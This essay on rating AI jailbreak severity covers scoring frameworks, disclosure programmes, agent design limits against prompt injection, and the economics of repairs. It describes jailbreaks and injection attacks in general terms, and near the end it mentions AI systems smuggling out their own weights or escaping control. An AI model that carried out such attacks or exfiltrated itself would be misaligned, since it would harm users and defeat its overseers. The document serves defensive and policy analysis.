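Some existing ratings for jailbreaks leave out capability gain. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, for example, bases its score on the share of companies and models a technique affects, how many subjects it works on, and how closely the answers match what the attacker wanted. An example with middling values on all of these gets 6.95 out of 10, and it would get the same score if the answers were already freely available to the public.

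In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of a different kind of scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding up four scores:

*total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponisation + discoverability*

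Breadth is the range of targets and kinds of attack for which the technique works, and a technique that works on only one flaw scores zero. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, so a published prompt gets the full score, while one that specialists took months to develop and kept secret gets zero.

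The draft treats skill at hacking separately from skill at using language models. The highest score for capability gain requires output at the level of a human expert, or output that makes experts much faster. A jailbreak that produces many possible exploits, only a few of which work, scores lower because the attacker still needs the expertise to tell which ones work. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

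*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a harmless example of a common database attack, of the sort found in tutorials, is CJS-0.

Because the scores are added together, a secret, difficult technique with the maximum capability gain of 4 and zeros elsewhere gets the same total as a technique that scores 1 on everything, although the first might be far more dangerous. Anthropic therefore treats the calculated level as a minimum, which reviewers can raise if, for instance, the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

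### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The framework also covers only cybersecurity, and its four axes closely resemble Anthropic's. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the company was involved. The first two axes determine a jailbreak's severity and the other two its likelihood, and the scores combine into a rating from low to critical.

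| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | About as capable at cyberattacks as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Experts have to guide the model throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
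| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain matters most here too, and it limits how high or low the rating can be. Tom's Hardware gives the example of using a model to flood a website with traffic until it fails. Criminals already sell this as a service, so the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing unless the model does it better. A jailbreak rated zero still needs attention, but the developer's ordinary policies and procedures are enough to deal with it.

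On this axis, a score of zero depends on how the jailbroken model compares with outside tools, while a three depends on how it compares with the same model without safeguards. If a model is no better than existing tools even without safeguards, a complete bypass seems to fit both scores. It should presumably get a zero, since the framework is about new danger, but graders will need a clear rule. A three also requires the jailbreak to leave the model's abilities nearly intact, so graders would have to measure the jailbreak tax.

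The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which many programs use to record their activity. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Suppose that someone had jailbroken a capable model just before then and got it to find the flaw. Write 1 for being able to find it and 0 for not being able to. The example assumes that no other tool could have found it at the time, so

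*capability gain in 2021 = 1 − 0 = 1*

The attacker would have had a way into a huge number of computers that nobody knew to protect. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so for the same model, the same jailbreak and the same output,

*capability gain today = 1 − 1 = 0*

The jailbreak goes from grave to CJS-0 because the alternatives have improved. A rating therefore needs a date, because models improve every few months and an old rating can be badly outdated.

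The example also shows that capability gain measures only how much a jailbreak adds to the danger. When a flaw first becomes public, attackers everywhere can start using it while many computers are still unprotected, so the damage may well rise just as the capability gain falls. Defenders may therefore face an emergency even when the jailbreak has a low rating.

The scale gives a similar result for Amazon's finding. The technique was easy to use and probably easy to discover, so it would score high on both of those axes. But if Anthropic's tests were right, it provided little or no capability gain. An outside body could check this by giving the same code to other models. The scales therefore turn much of the argument between Sacks and Amodei into a question that an experiment can answer. They also favour the company that drafted the first one, which is a reason for someone else to run the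 experiment.

### Who sets the baseline

The result of such an experiment depends on which alternative models are included. At least five of the models in Anthropic's comparison were its own. Attackers could use those models, but counting them also means that a company can make its next jailbreak look less serious by releasing capable models now. Anthropic's case would have been weaker if it had not also tested models from OpenAI and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi.

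Graders also have to decide whether to count outputs that other models produce only when jailbroken. Universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 were cheap to find in FAR.AI's tests, so in practice an attacker could use a jailbroken Grok. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) notes that an attacker refused by one model can move to the next.

If the baseline includes rivals' jailbroken models, though, each company can use the others' weak safeguards to excuse its own. Suppose four companies' models can all be jailbroken to do the same dangerous task. Each company can truthfully rate the capability gain from its own jailbreak as zero, because attackers could still use the other three models. Yet if all four companies fixed the problem, attackers would lose the ability altogether. Capability gain works well for deciding which jailbreak one company should fix first,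 but poorly for deciding what the industry should fix together.

The baseline also depends on the attacker's skill. Anthropic's draft gives its highest score to jailbreaks that help experts, which makes sense if the main fear is an attack that nobody could have carried out before. But there are many more beginners than experts, and a jailbreak that gives thousands of people the abilities of a mediocre hacker could lead to more total damage than one that makes ten experts twice as fast.

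Jailbreak ratings could also share a weakness of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have long used to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that CVSS scores proved a poor guide to what to fix first because they ignore whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected computer is used for. The same jailbreak is a nuisance on a shop's support chatbot and a serious danger on an AI agent that can control a company's main systems, but none of the four axes in either scale records where the model is running.

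### When minor findings add up

Both scales rate jailbreaks one at a time, but an attacker can combine them. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps and an attacker has five narrow jailbreaks, one for each step. Each jailbreak might be CJS-1, but together they help with the whole attack, which could justify a rating much higher than CJS-2. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, adding up the five jailbreaks would give only about the seriousness of a single CJS-2.

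Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise the severity level of a jailbreak that combines with other unresolved findings. This works only if someone sees all the findings together. Different researchers may report them months apart or to different companies, and an attacker may use several companies' models.

Findings that score zero for capability gain are harder to deal with, because scoring stops there. Existing tools may be able to do each step of an attack, while the new danger lies in one model doing all the steps quickly and without supervision. Mythos was unusual because it could link steps together. Several findings that each score zero could therefore add up to a serious capability, much as harmless answers to a mosaic prompt can combine into forbidden content.

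Other companies besides Amazon also called the White House, which matters for the same reason. The public debate has been almost entirely about Amazon's report. What the other companies told officials is unknown, and their findings might have been duplicates, trivial, or more serious in combination.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a scale that addresses part of the problem. One of its four axes, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single message, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. A jailbreak that lasts through a long task can cover every step of an attack. Depth would also capture some of the jailbreak tax, because a technique that doesn't seem to weaken the model in one answer may ruin a task that takes hours.

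### Developers grading their own failures

Companies currently decide for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is, often by rules they do not publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives companies a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. One developer can also give a finding its highest severity rating while another shows little interest in the same finding.

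Before a release, commercial incentives can instead lead a company to stress how dangerous its model would be without safeguards, because this makes the model sound impressive. The company may then play down a failure of those safeguards. The security researcher Peter Girnus made this criticism of Anthropic in June, saying that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

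When developers grade the jailbreaks of their own models, outsiders cannot resolve apparent conflicts in the evidence. At the end of June, Anthropic said that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor. But CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for the model, the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. Both statements could be true if the institute had attacked an earlier version or unlocked only low-risk behaviour. Readers could check this if the rating were published with the reasons for it.

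Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Managers could overrule the expert, but they would have to sign off each time, and the company would publish how often they overruled the expert. In the longer term, they want an independent organisation to do the grading. CNAS would give the task to two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other companies' models.

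Government graders would have better access to secret intelligence about attackers, which could matter a lot if a foreign group really had used the Fable jailbreak. But a government can have a dispute with a company, as this one did, and may want to use a model's hacking abilities itself. An independent body with published rules and the right to test every major model seems better for routine ratings. The government would supply intelligence and decide what to do in an emergency.

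Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If the body takes on jailbreak ratings, it could get the three companies to use the same rules, but it would be grading the companies that created it.

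## The case for treating model safety as a continuing security problem

Companies need scales for rating jailbreaks only if jailbreaks will keep appearing. Many security researchers expect that they will, and conclude that developers should treat model safety as a security problem that never closes. The argument has four premises:

1. Attackers adapt when a safeguard blocks them.
2. No known set of safeguards stops every attack.
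3. Models, the tools they use and the tasks people give them keep changing.
4. Developers can limit the damage by finding and repairing failures quickly.

If all four are true, safety work has to continue after a model's release, and no single test can certify a model as permanently safe.

Attackers are interested in learning to jailbreak models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested. This record supports the argument better than the impossibility proofs do, because it concerns real products.

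Old test results become less useful as models and their uses change. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) points out that safety training improves one version of one model, so developers have to repeat the work when the model changes. New uses also create new ways to fail. Damianakis and Psounis warn that an attack can compromise an AI agent's memory or use of tools even when its final answer is harmless, so a test that checks only answers would miss the attack.

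None of this shows that continuing work is worthwhile, because if repairs did no good, the sensible conclusion would be not to release the model. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise about repair, and the most serious objections are to that premise.

### Accidents and opponents

Engineers in older industries distinguish safety, which means preventing accidents, from security, which means defending against attackers. In aviation, safety rules cover maintenance and flight procedures, while security covers passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to AI.

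Accident rates are fairly stable, so engineers can estimate them from past failures. Attackers look for the weakest point and change their methods, which makes past failures a poor guide. The two aims also differ mathematically:

*safety: minimise the average harm over ordinary inputs*

*security: minimise the harm from the worst input an attacker can find*

A model can be safer than another in ordinary use but less secure against attackers. Suppose model A has one reliable trigger for a harmful answer, which ordinary users hit by accident once in a million requests. Model B gives harmful answers at random, once in 10,000 requests, whatever the prompt. Over ten million ordinary requests, A fails about ten times and B about 1,000 times. But an attacker who knows A's trigger succeeds every time, while an attacker using B needs 10,000 attempts on average.

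Safety and security also use different tools. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) compares two ways of protecting a message. A checksum is a number calculated from the message so that the recipient can detect accidental errors. If the message is 4, 7, 2 and the checksum is the sum, 13, the recipient can detect a transmission error that turns the 7 into a 9. But someone who makes the same change on purpose can also change the checksum to 15, and the recipient won't notice. To make deliberate changes detectable, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

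Trained refusal began as a safeguard against plain requests, but as Qi and colleagues observe, a determined attacker won't make a plain request and give up when refused. They also warn against dismissing a safeguard as useless because an attacker can get past it, since it still prevents a great deal of accidental harm.

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. The distinction is clear in theory but harder to apply to jailbreaks, because a real novelist and a poisoner can send the same prompt.

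The distinction helps explain an old disagreement. Critics used to say that jailbreaks hardly mattered because the bomb-making instructions they produced were naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues replied that a broken guardrail is a security failure even when the immediate harm is small, and that studying such failures early would prepare developers for more dangerous models. Models have since become much more dangerous, so that advice looks sound. But the dispute over Fable 5 showed that not every broken guardrail is an emergency.

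A company that concentrates on either safety or security can neglect the other. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models and found 299 matches for "safety" but only five for "security", none of them about attacks on the model. The two aims can also conflict. For example, training an image classifier to withstand the worst attacks often makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures.

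Guardrails may also affect who is legally responsible for harm. In the United States, a company that released a model without guardrails could be liable for harm the model caused. If the company followed good practice and a user deliberately broke the guardrails, a court might decide that the user, not the company, caused the harm. Qi and colleagues stress that this area of law is unsettled.

### Raising the cost of an attack

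Apostol Vassilev's proof about guardrails has a gap, but his practical advice does not depend on the proof. According to NIST, he recommends that red teams constantly search for new adversarial prompts, that developers update the guardrails against whatever the red teams find, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. His goal is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

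For an attacker who wants money, a simple model shows how these activities work together. An attack is profitable if

*earnings per day × days until the repair > cost of finding the jailbreak*

Suppose a jailbreak costs $5,000 to find and earns a fraudster $500 a day. If the developer takes 30 days to fix the weakness, the fraudster earns $15,000 and makes a profit. If the fix takes five days, the fraudster earns $2,500 and loses money. The developer could also make the attack unprofitable with a 30-day fix by raising the cost of finding the jailbreak to $20,000.

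The model also shows where the approach is weak. If 100 criminals split the $5,000 cost, each pays only $50. A state or a terrorist group may not care about profit, in which case only a lack of resources would stop it. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, claimed more modestly in *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, that enough effort "deters a lot of people". Neither Sharma nor Vassilev specifies how much would be enough.

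Constant red-teaming is becoming cheaper because software can do more of it. Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson co-founded Gray Swan, a security firm that sells the defences it recommends. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, Kolter says that the firm's automated attacker, Shade, did better than human red-teamers in a recent competition. Fredrikson adds that the result holds for a fixed amount of time and a specific set of tasks. Ordinary commercial models are bad at this work because they refuse to attack other models, so Gray Swan trains its own. Attackers could do the same, and it is unclear whether they or defenders will gain more.

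Developers can automatically run a standard series of attacks whenever the model, the system prompt or an agent's settings change. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, recommends this in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. This would catch old weaknesses that have returned, though it would not find new kinds of attack.

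When an attack succeeds, the fix may be outside the model. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), the team running the system may have to change a prompt, a filter, a data source or an agent's permissions, or return to an earlier model version. If an attacker has planted something in an agent's memory, the team has to find and isolate it. The survey therefore recommends recording which documents the system retrieved, which tools it used and which actions a person approved, as well as the conversation.

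### Limits on agents

Designers can also assume that someone will fool the model, and limit the harm that results. This matters most for prompt injection, in which an outsider's text makes an agent act against its owner's interests.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three properties that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker might control, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read a malicious email, collect its owner's secrets and send them to the attacker. An agent missing any one of them cannot carry out this theft. Willison notes that when researchers report such attacks, companies usually fix the product by blocking the route the data took out.

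Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. It widens the last ability to include changing things, such as deleting files, and widens private data to include sensitive systems. An agent may have at most two of the three abilities in one session. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise it. Meta gives these hypothetical examples:

| Agent | What it can do | What the developer restricts |
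|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Read the open web and use private details | A person confirms every booking and payment |
| Web research assistant | Read the open web and send requests to any site | It runs in an isolated browser with little private data |
| Internal programming agent | Use and change company systems | It reads only material from trusted authors |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that outsiders can trick into misusing its powers. One simple precaution is to limit an agent's powers, while it reads someone's text, to those its owner would give that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do. If the remaining risk is still too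 great, David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

These limits work even when the model is completely fooled, which is a major advantage over filters. But they make agents less useful. Meta warns that a tired employee may approve a dangerous action without reading it, and says that some background tasks will not fit the rule because nobody is there to approve anything.

The rule also does little against jailbreaks. A chatbot can explain how to make a weapon without access to private data or the ability to send anything. Meta lists help for attackers among the dangers its rule does not cover. The closest equivalent for jailbreaks is to restrict who can use the most dangerous abilities, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

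### How researchers report jailbreaks

Developers can repair only the weaknesses they know about, and outsiders find many of these. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific programmes for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, researchers have to apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Anthropic uses an internal grading guide to set payments according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

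Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open but does not pay for findings. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic.

Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI instead gives an email address for reporting them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google lets users mark an answer as unsafe, but gives them no way to describe the method that produced it.

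Companies treat ordinary software flaws differently. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical bug bounties, the rewards it pays for such flaws.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence, since a record of a reported danger could later help someone prove negligence. They also warn that a researcher who cannot report a jailbreak safely, or who would have to stay silent about it indefinitely, may publish it or sell it to criminals.

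Under one proposal, developers would accept jailbreak reports all year, for every serious kind of harm, and publish their grading rules. Confidentiality agreements would still cover dangerous prompts and answers. But researchers could tell governments and other affected companies about a weakness, and could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed it or a deadline had passed. Developers would also regularly share jailbreak data and defences with one another.

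In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house. It would check each jailbreak report, alert every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the companies a limited period to respond before publication. The companies would fund rewards for researchers, and the clearing house would publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

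Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center has received reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs between companies. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers choose to respond.

The proposed clearing house would make the premise about quick repair more plausible, because at present a report of a jailbreak that works on four companies' models may reach only one of them, and attackers can go on using it against the other three. But a collection of unrepaired jailbreaks would be valuable to thieves, and publishing after a deadline is safest when the repair closes the flaw. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reflects this difficulty. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of security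 vulnerabilities, but it counts a flaw as a vulnerability only if a technical fix is feasible. It includes universal jailbreaks and a few other severe safeguard failures, and treats most unwanted model behaviour separately.

### Why retraining is not patching

Programmers know how to fix a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write data outside the memory set aside for it. They make the program check the size of the data first. Fredrikson uses this example to show where the comparison between models and software fails, because nobody has an equally clear fix for a model that an attacker can fool.

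David C makes the same point about SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop this by marking the user's text as data, so the database never treats it as a command. A language model has no such division between data and instructions. Training can teach it to give less weight to instructions in certain places, but cannot guarantee that it will ignore them.

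Retraining a classifier on a reported jailbreak makes that jailbreak and similar ones less likely to work, but does not necessarily remove the underlying weakness. Lin and colleagues also warn that fixing one problem may create another. For example, the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 increased the number of harmless programming requests that were blocked.

Kolter replies that people use ordinary software productively even though nobody has rid it of flaws. The aim is a better balance between usefulness and security. Vassilev likewise argues only that new rules make attacks harder, because prompts that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones. On this view, a repair is useful if it makes the next jailbreak harder.

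The effect of a repair can be measured by how much the next jailbreak costs to find. If the first cost $5,000 and a variant that evades the repair costs $200, the repair achieved little. If the next one also costs $5,000, the attacker has to pay the full price again, and if it costs $50,000, the system as a whole has become stronger. The evidence so far is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks after repairs to GPT-5.6, but its tests of two earlier systems suggest that sustained work can make attacks much harder.

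Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right, a company still needs to know which weaknesses to work on.

In one respect, repairing a hosted model is easier than patching software. Many software users put off installing updates, so attackers can exploit a flaw long after the developer has fixed it. A company that hosts its own model can protect every user at once by changing its classifier.

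### Harm that no repair can undo

The premise that quick repair limits damage holds for harm that builds up over time, but not for a single catastrophic misuse. If a fraud would claim ten victims a day for 100 days, stopping it after ten days spares 900 people. But if someone uses a jailbreak to make and release a dangerous virus, repairing the model afterwards does not protect anyone from that release.

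One objection is that there may still be time to prevent a catastrophe after a jailbreak. Making a biological weapon takes materials, laboratory work and time, so monitoring may reveal the plan before anyone is hurt. This helps only if the company notices the plan and can act on it. An attacker who already has the instructions can stop using the model, and a cyberattack may take hours instead of months.

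Security involves limiting harm in advance as well as repairing failures. A bank investigates thefts, but it also keeps most of its money in a vault. Qi and colleagues say that where failure would be catastrophic, security must limit the harm even in the worst case. For an AI developer, this may mean withholding a dangerous ability, restricting it to vetted users, or delaying the release until the safeguards are stronger.

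This reply changes the argument somewhat. For fraud and many cyberattacks, a developer can reasonably release a model with imperfect safeguards and improve them as attacks appear. For mass-casualty weapons, it has to judge by a demanding standard whether the model is safe enough to release, and should assume that some attackers will get past the safeguards. A new jailbreak or tool could later make that judgement wrong, so work on safety has to continue after release, but it can't replace the judgement made beforehand.

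### Weights that nobody can recall

Developers cannot update or monitor other people's copies of an open model, so an attacker who finds a commercial model too well protected can turn to an open one. Kimi K2.7, which matched the jailbroken Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, comes from Moonshot AI, a company known for its open models. If an open model can do what the attacker wants equally well, better safeguards on Fable hardly hinder the attacker.

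Safeguards do hinder an attacker who needs something that open models cannot do. As long as the most capable protected models are ahead of open ones, their safeguards delay attackers' access to new abilities. If open models took nine months to catch up, defenders with early access would have that long to find and repair flaws in important software. The benefit depends on whether defenders use the time, and it shrinks if open models catch up faster.

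Companies should review old safeguards as well as add new ones, and consider relaxing a filter once open models offer attackers the help it blocks.

Most of the security work for an open model has to happen before release. The developer should test the model with its safety training removed, because some users will remove it. After release, protection has to come from outside the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that anyone who hosts a model for others, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse. This requirement would cover many users of open models, but not a criminal who runs one on a private computer.

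Narayanan and Kapoor also argue for judging each open model by the risk its release adds, instead of treating all open models as equally dangerous. In 2024 they concluded that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, but a substantial risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent. Models have become far better at hacking since then, so the conclusion about software flaws needs reassessing, but the method still applies.

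### Safety outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor's main challenge is more basic. They argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe, because the answer depends on how people use it. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a malicious link. The email may mention only an urgent project deadline. The danger is in the page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. A model that refused to write any such email would have to refuse ordinary emails too.

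Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same argument about biology and disinformation. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask also come up in legitimate research, and a propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories and add the misleading context later. None of this requires a jailbreak. They consider jailbreaks potentially fixable, but think that even a model nobody could jailbreak would remain open to misuse. They make exceptions for some outputs, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

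They conclude that most defences should be placed where attacks arrive. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious websites can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. Red-teaming should give early warning of new ways attackers can use AI, and outsiders should lead it, because a developer has little incentive to discover misuse that it cannot prevent.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some measures work best in the model and others in the system around it or in the wider world, so a blanket rule favouring either is unhelpful. This seems right. The phishing example is still convincing, but detailed instructions for purifying a nerve agent are dangerous in themselves, unlike an email about a deadline. A model or its classifiers can often recognise such instructions without knowing who is asking.

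The biology example is also out of date. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the information models gave was already easy to find online, and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a moderately trained person make a known weapon. Deployed systems can also use more context than the model alone, including a user's verified identity and earlier conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expected monitoring accounts to be much easier than judging single requests, since an analyst can look at hundreds of messages and perhaps the attack that followed.

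Narayanan and Kapoor's essay supports much of the case for treating model safety as a continuing security problem. If safety depends on how people use a model, certifying the model alone can't establish that it is safe, and new uses will need new checks. But much of the work then falls to email providers, social networks and others who did not build the model and do not profit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of that cost, but they knew of no legal means of making them pay.

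## Whether security should come before wider debates about AI risk

If the work of securing models never ends, nobody can finish it before turning to other risks, such as mass unemployment or AI systems that escape human control. Some researchers nonetheless argue that security should come first. The strength of their case depends on what they mean by "security" and by "first".

### Kolter's argument

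Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and sits on OpenAI's board, has discussed the dangers of AI in several interviews, including one with the podcaster Harry Stebbings in 2024. He argues that a model does not reliably follow its specification, the rules its developer has set, when someone attacks it. He thinks developers should deal with this weakness first because it lets attackers misuse whatever the model can do, which makes other risks worse.

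In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, a February 2025 conversation with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Kolter expects three kinds of danger to become serious in turn. First, outsiders manipulate a model against its own user, for instance through a prompt injection in an email. Later, models become capable enough to help malicious users with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Finally, an AI system may act in ways that nobody can control. Kolter thinks progress on the first two would help with the third but would not be enough. It would help, in his view, because a model that follows directions more reliably is easier to control.

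Kolter expects the dangers to arrive in this order, but says "we don't want to deal with these serially, because the bigger concerns are bigger". Kolter thinks it would be a mistake to spend a year on prompt injection and ignore everything else, and that loss of control probably needs more research than it gets. This position is milder than the last step of the argument sounds.

At OpenAI, Kolter leads a four-person panel that can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe. He told the Associated Press that the panel deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (Fortune, 2025). *Zico Kolter* (Stebbings, 2024) also lists him as chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, which sells protection against the attacks in question. His commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from neither company.

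### Brundage's argument

The policy researcher Miles Brundage reaches a similar-sounding conclusion about a different problem in *Why Security Comes First*, an essay written shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. He defines security as being impossible to steal or tamper with, and his main worry is that foreign spies or criminals will copy a company's most capable model.

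One of Brundage's reasons is timing. Experts who had interviewed staff at the leading companies thought the companies were years away from withstanding a well-resourced attack by a country such as China or Russia, even if they tried hard. According to a summary of the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, most of the companies had reached only level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale. Level 5, the level needed to stop the most capable states, could take five years of research and development.

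Brundage also argues that other protections depend on security. A government cannot regulate a technology that keeps spreading, and a developer cannot make a model controllable while outsiders are poisoning its training data. The last reason is that companies have weak incentives to invest in security. A company may never find out that someone has copied its model, and much of the resulting harm would fall on other people. If it alone spent heavily on security, it would also risk falling behind its competitors.

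### Three meanings of "AI security"

Kolter and Brundage are concerned with different things, and people also use "AI security" to mean a third, the use of AI in ordinary cybersecurity. Kolter complains in the Latent Space interview that listeners often confuse this with the security of AI systems.

| Meaning | What needs protection | Evidence that protection is inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Security of models | Users and the public, against people who manipulate a model | Successful jailbreaks and prompt injections |
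| Security of developers | Weights, training data and designs, against thieves and saboteurs | Break-ins, and tests of the companies' own defences |
| Cybersecurity in an age of AI | Ordinary networks, against attackers who use AI | Rates of AI-assisted attacks, and tests of what models can break into |

Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on another. A company could protect its weights from theft and still sell access to a model that anyone can jailbreak, while a thief could steal a model that nobody can jailbreak and remove its safety training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps finding universal jailbreaks, which supports Kolter's first step but isn't evidence about theft. AI companies' low security ratings support Brundage's claim but don't measure how well their models resist jailbreaking.

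Kolter also doubts that protecting weights would achieve as much as its advocates hope, and calls the prevention of weight theft "only a small piece of the puzzle". Someone with an ordinary account can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a method called distillation, which reproduces much of the original's ability at far less than the original cost. The company can't completely prevent this, because it has to let customers use the model. If a rival released an open copy a year later, even perfect protection of the weights would have delayed the spread of those abilities by only a year.

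Brundage could answer that a year is worth having, and that distillation copies only part of a model's abilities while theft copies all of them at once. But the exchange shows that people can agree security comes first and still disagree about which work to fund.

### Three meanings of "first"

"Security comes first" might mean that security is the most urgent problem, that other work depends on it, or that it deserves the most money and attention. An argument for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

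Urgency depends on how long the work takes as well as on when the danger arrives:

*latest safe starting date = date of need − time the work takes*

Suppose a company will need level 5 security in three years, but reaching it takes five. The company is already two years late. Suppose it will also need a new safety technique in three years, and developing the technique takes one. The company could wait two years to start on the technique and still meet the deadline, even if the technique would prevent far more harm than the security would.

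This is Brundage's best argument. Secure chips and data centres are physical things that take years to build, and staff have to wait for security clearances. But Brundage expects AI to speed up safety research, because one model can help make the next one safer. That only works if the first model is reasonably trustworthy, and establishing whether it is takes safety research.

The argument from construction times does not apply to Kolter's problem. Anthropic trained and deployed a classifier against a specific jailbreak in less than three weeks during the Fable 5 suspension. A lasting solution to jailbreaks would take much longer, but nobody can calculate when work on it would need to start because nobody knows what it would consist of.

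The claim that other work depends on security is partly right. An order to withdraw a dangerous model achieves little if thieves already have copies, and a safety rule offers no protection against an attacker who can bypass it with the right prompt. But plenty of work on AI risk, such as government planning for job losses or stockpiling of vaccines, does not depend on either kind of security.

The security of AI developers depends in turn on work on loss of control. Kolter mentions that an AI system might smuggle its own weights out of the company, and at the *Paris AI Security Forum 2025*, Shlegeris warned security specialists that advanced AI could be an insider threat. If so, a company cannot fully secure its weights without knowing how its own models behave, so the two problems have to be worked on together.

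The remaining sense of "first" concerns money, which should go where the next million dollars would prevent the most harm. The size of a problem is a poor guide to this. Suppose that misuse through jailbreaks accounts for 60% of all the expected harm from AI and loss of control for 10%. If another million dollars would prevent 0.1% of the total expected harm when spent on jailbreaks and 1% when spent on loss of control, it should go to loss of control.

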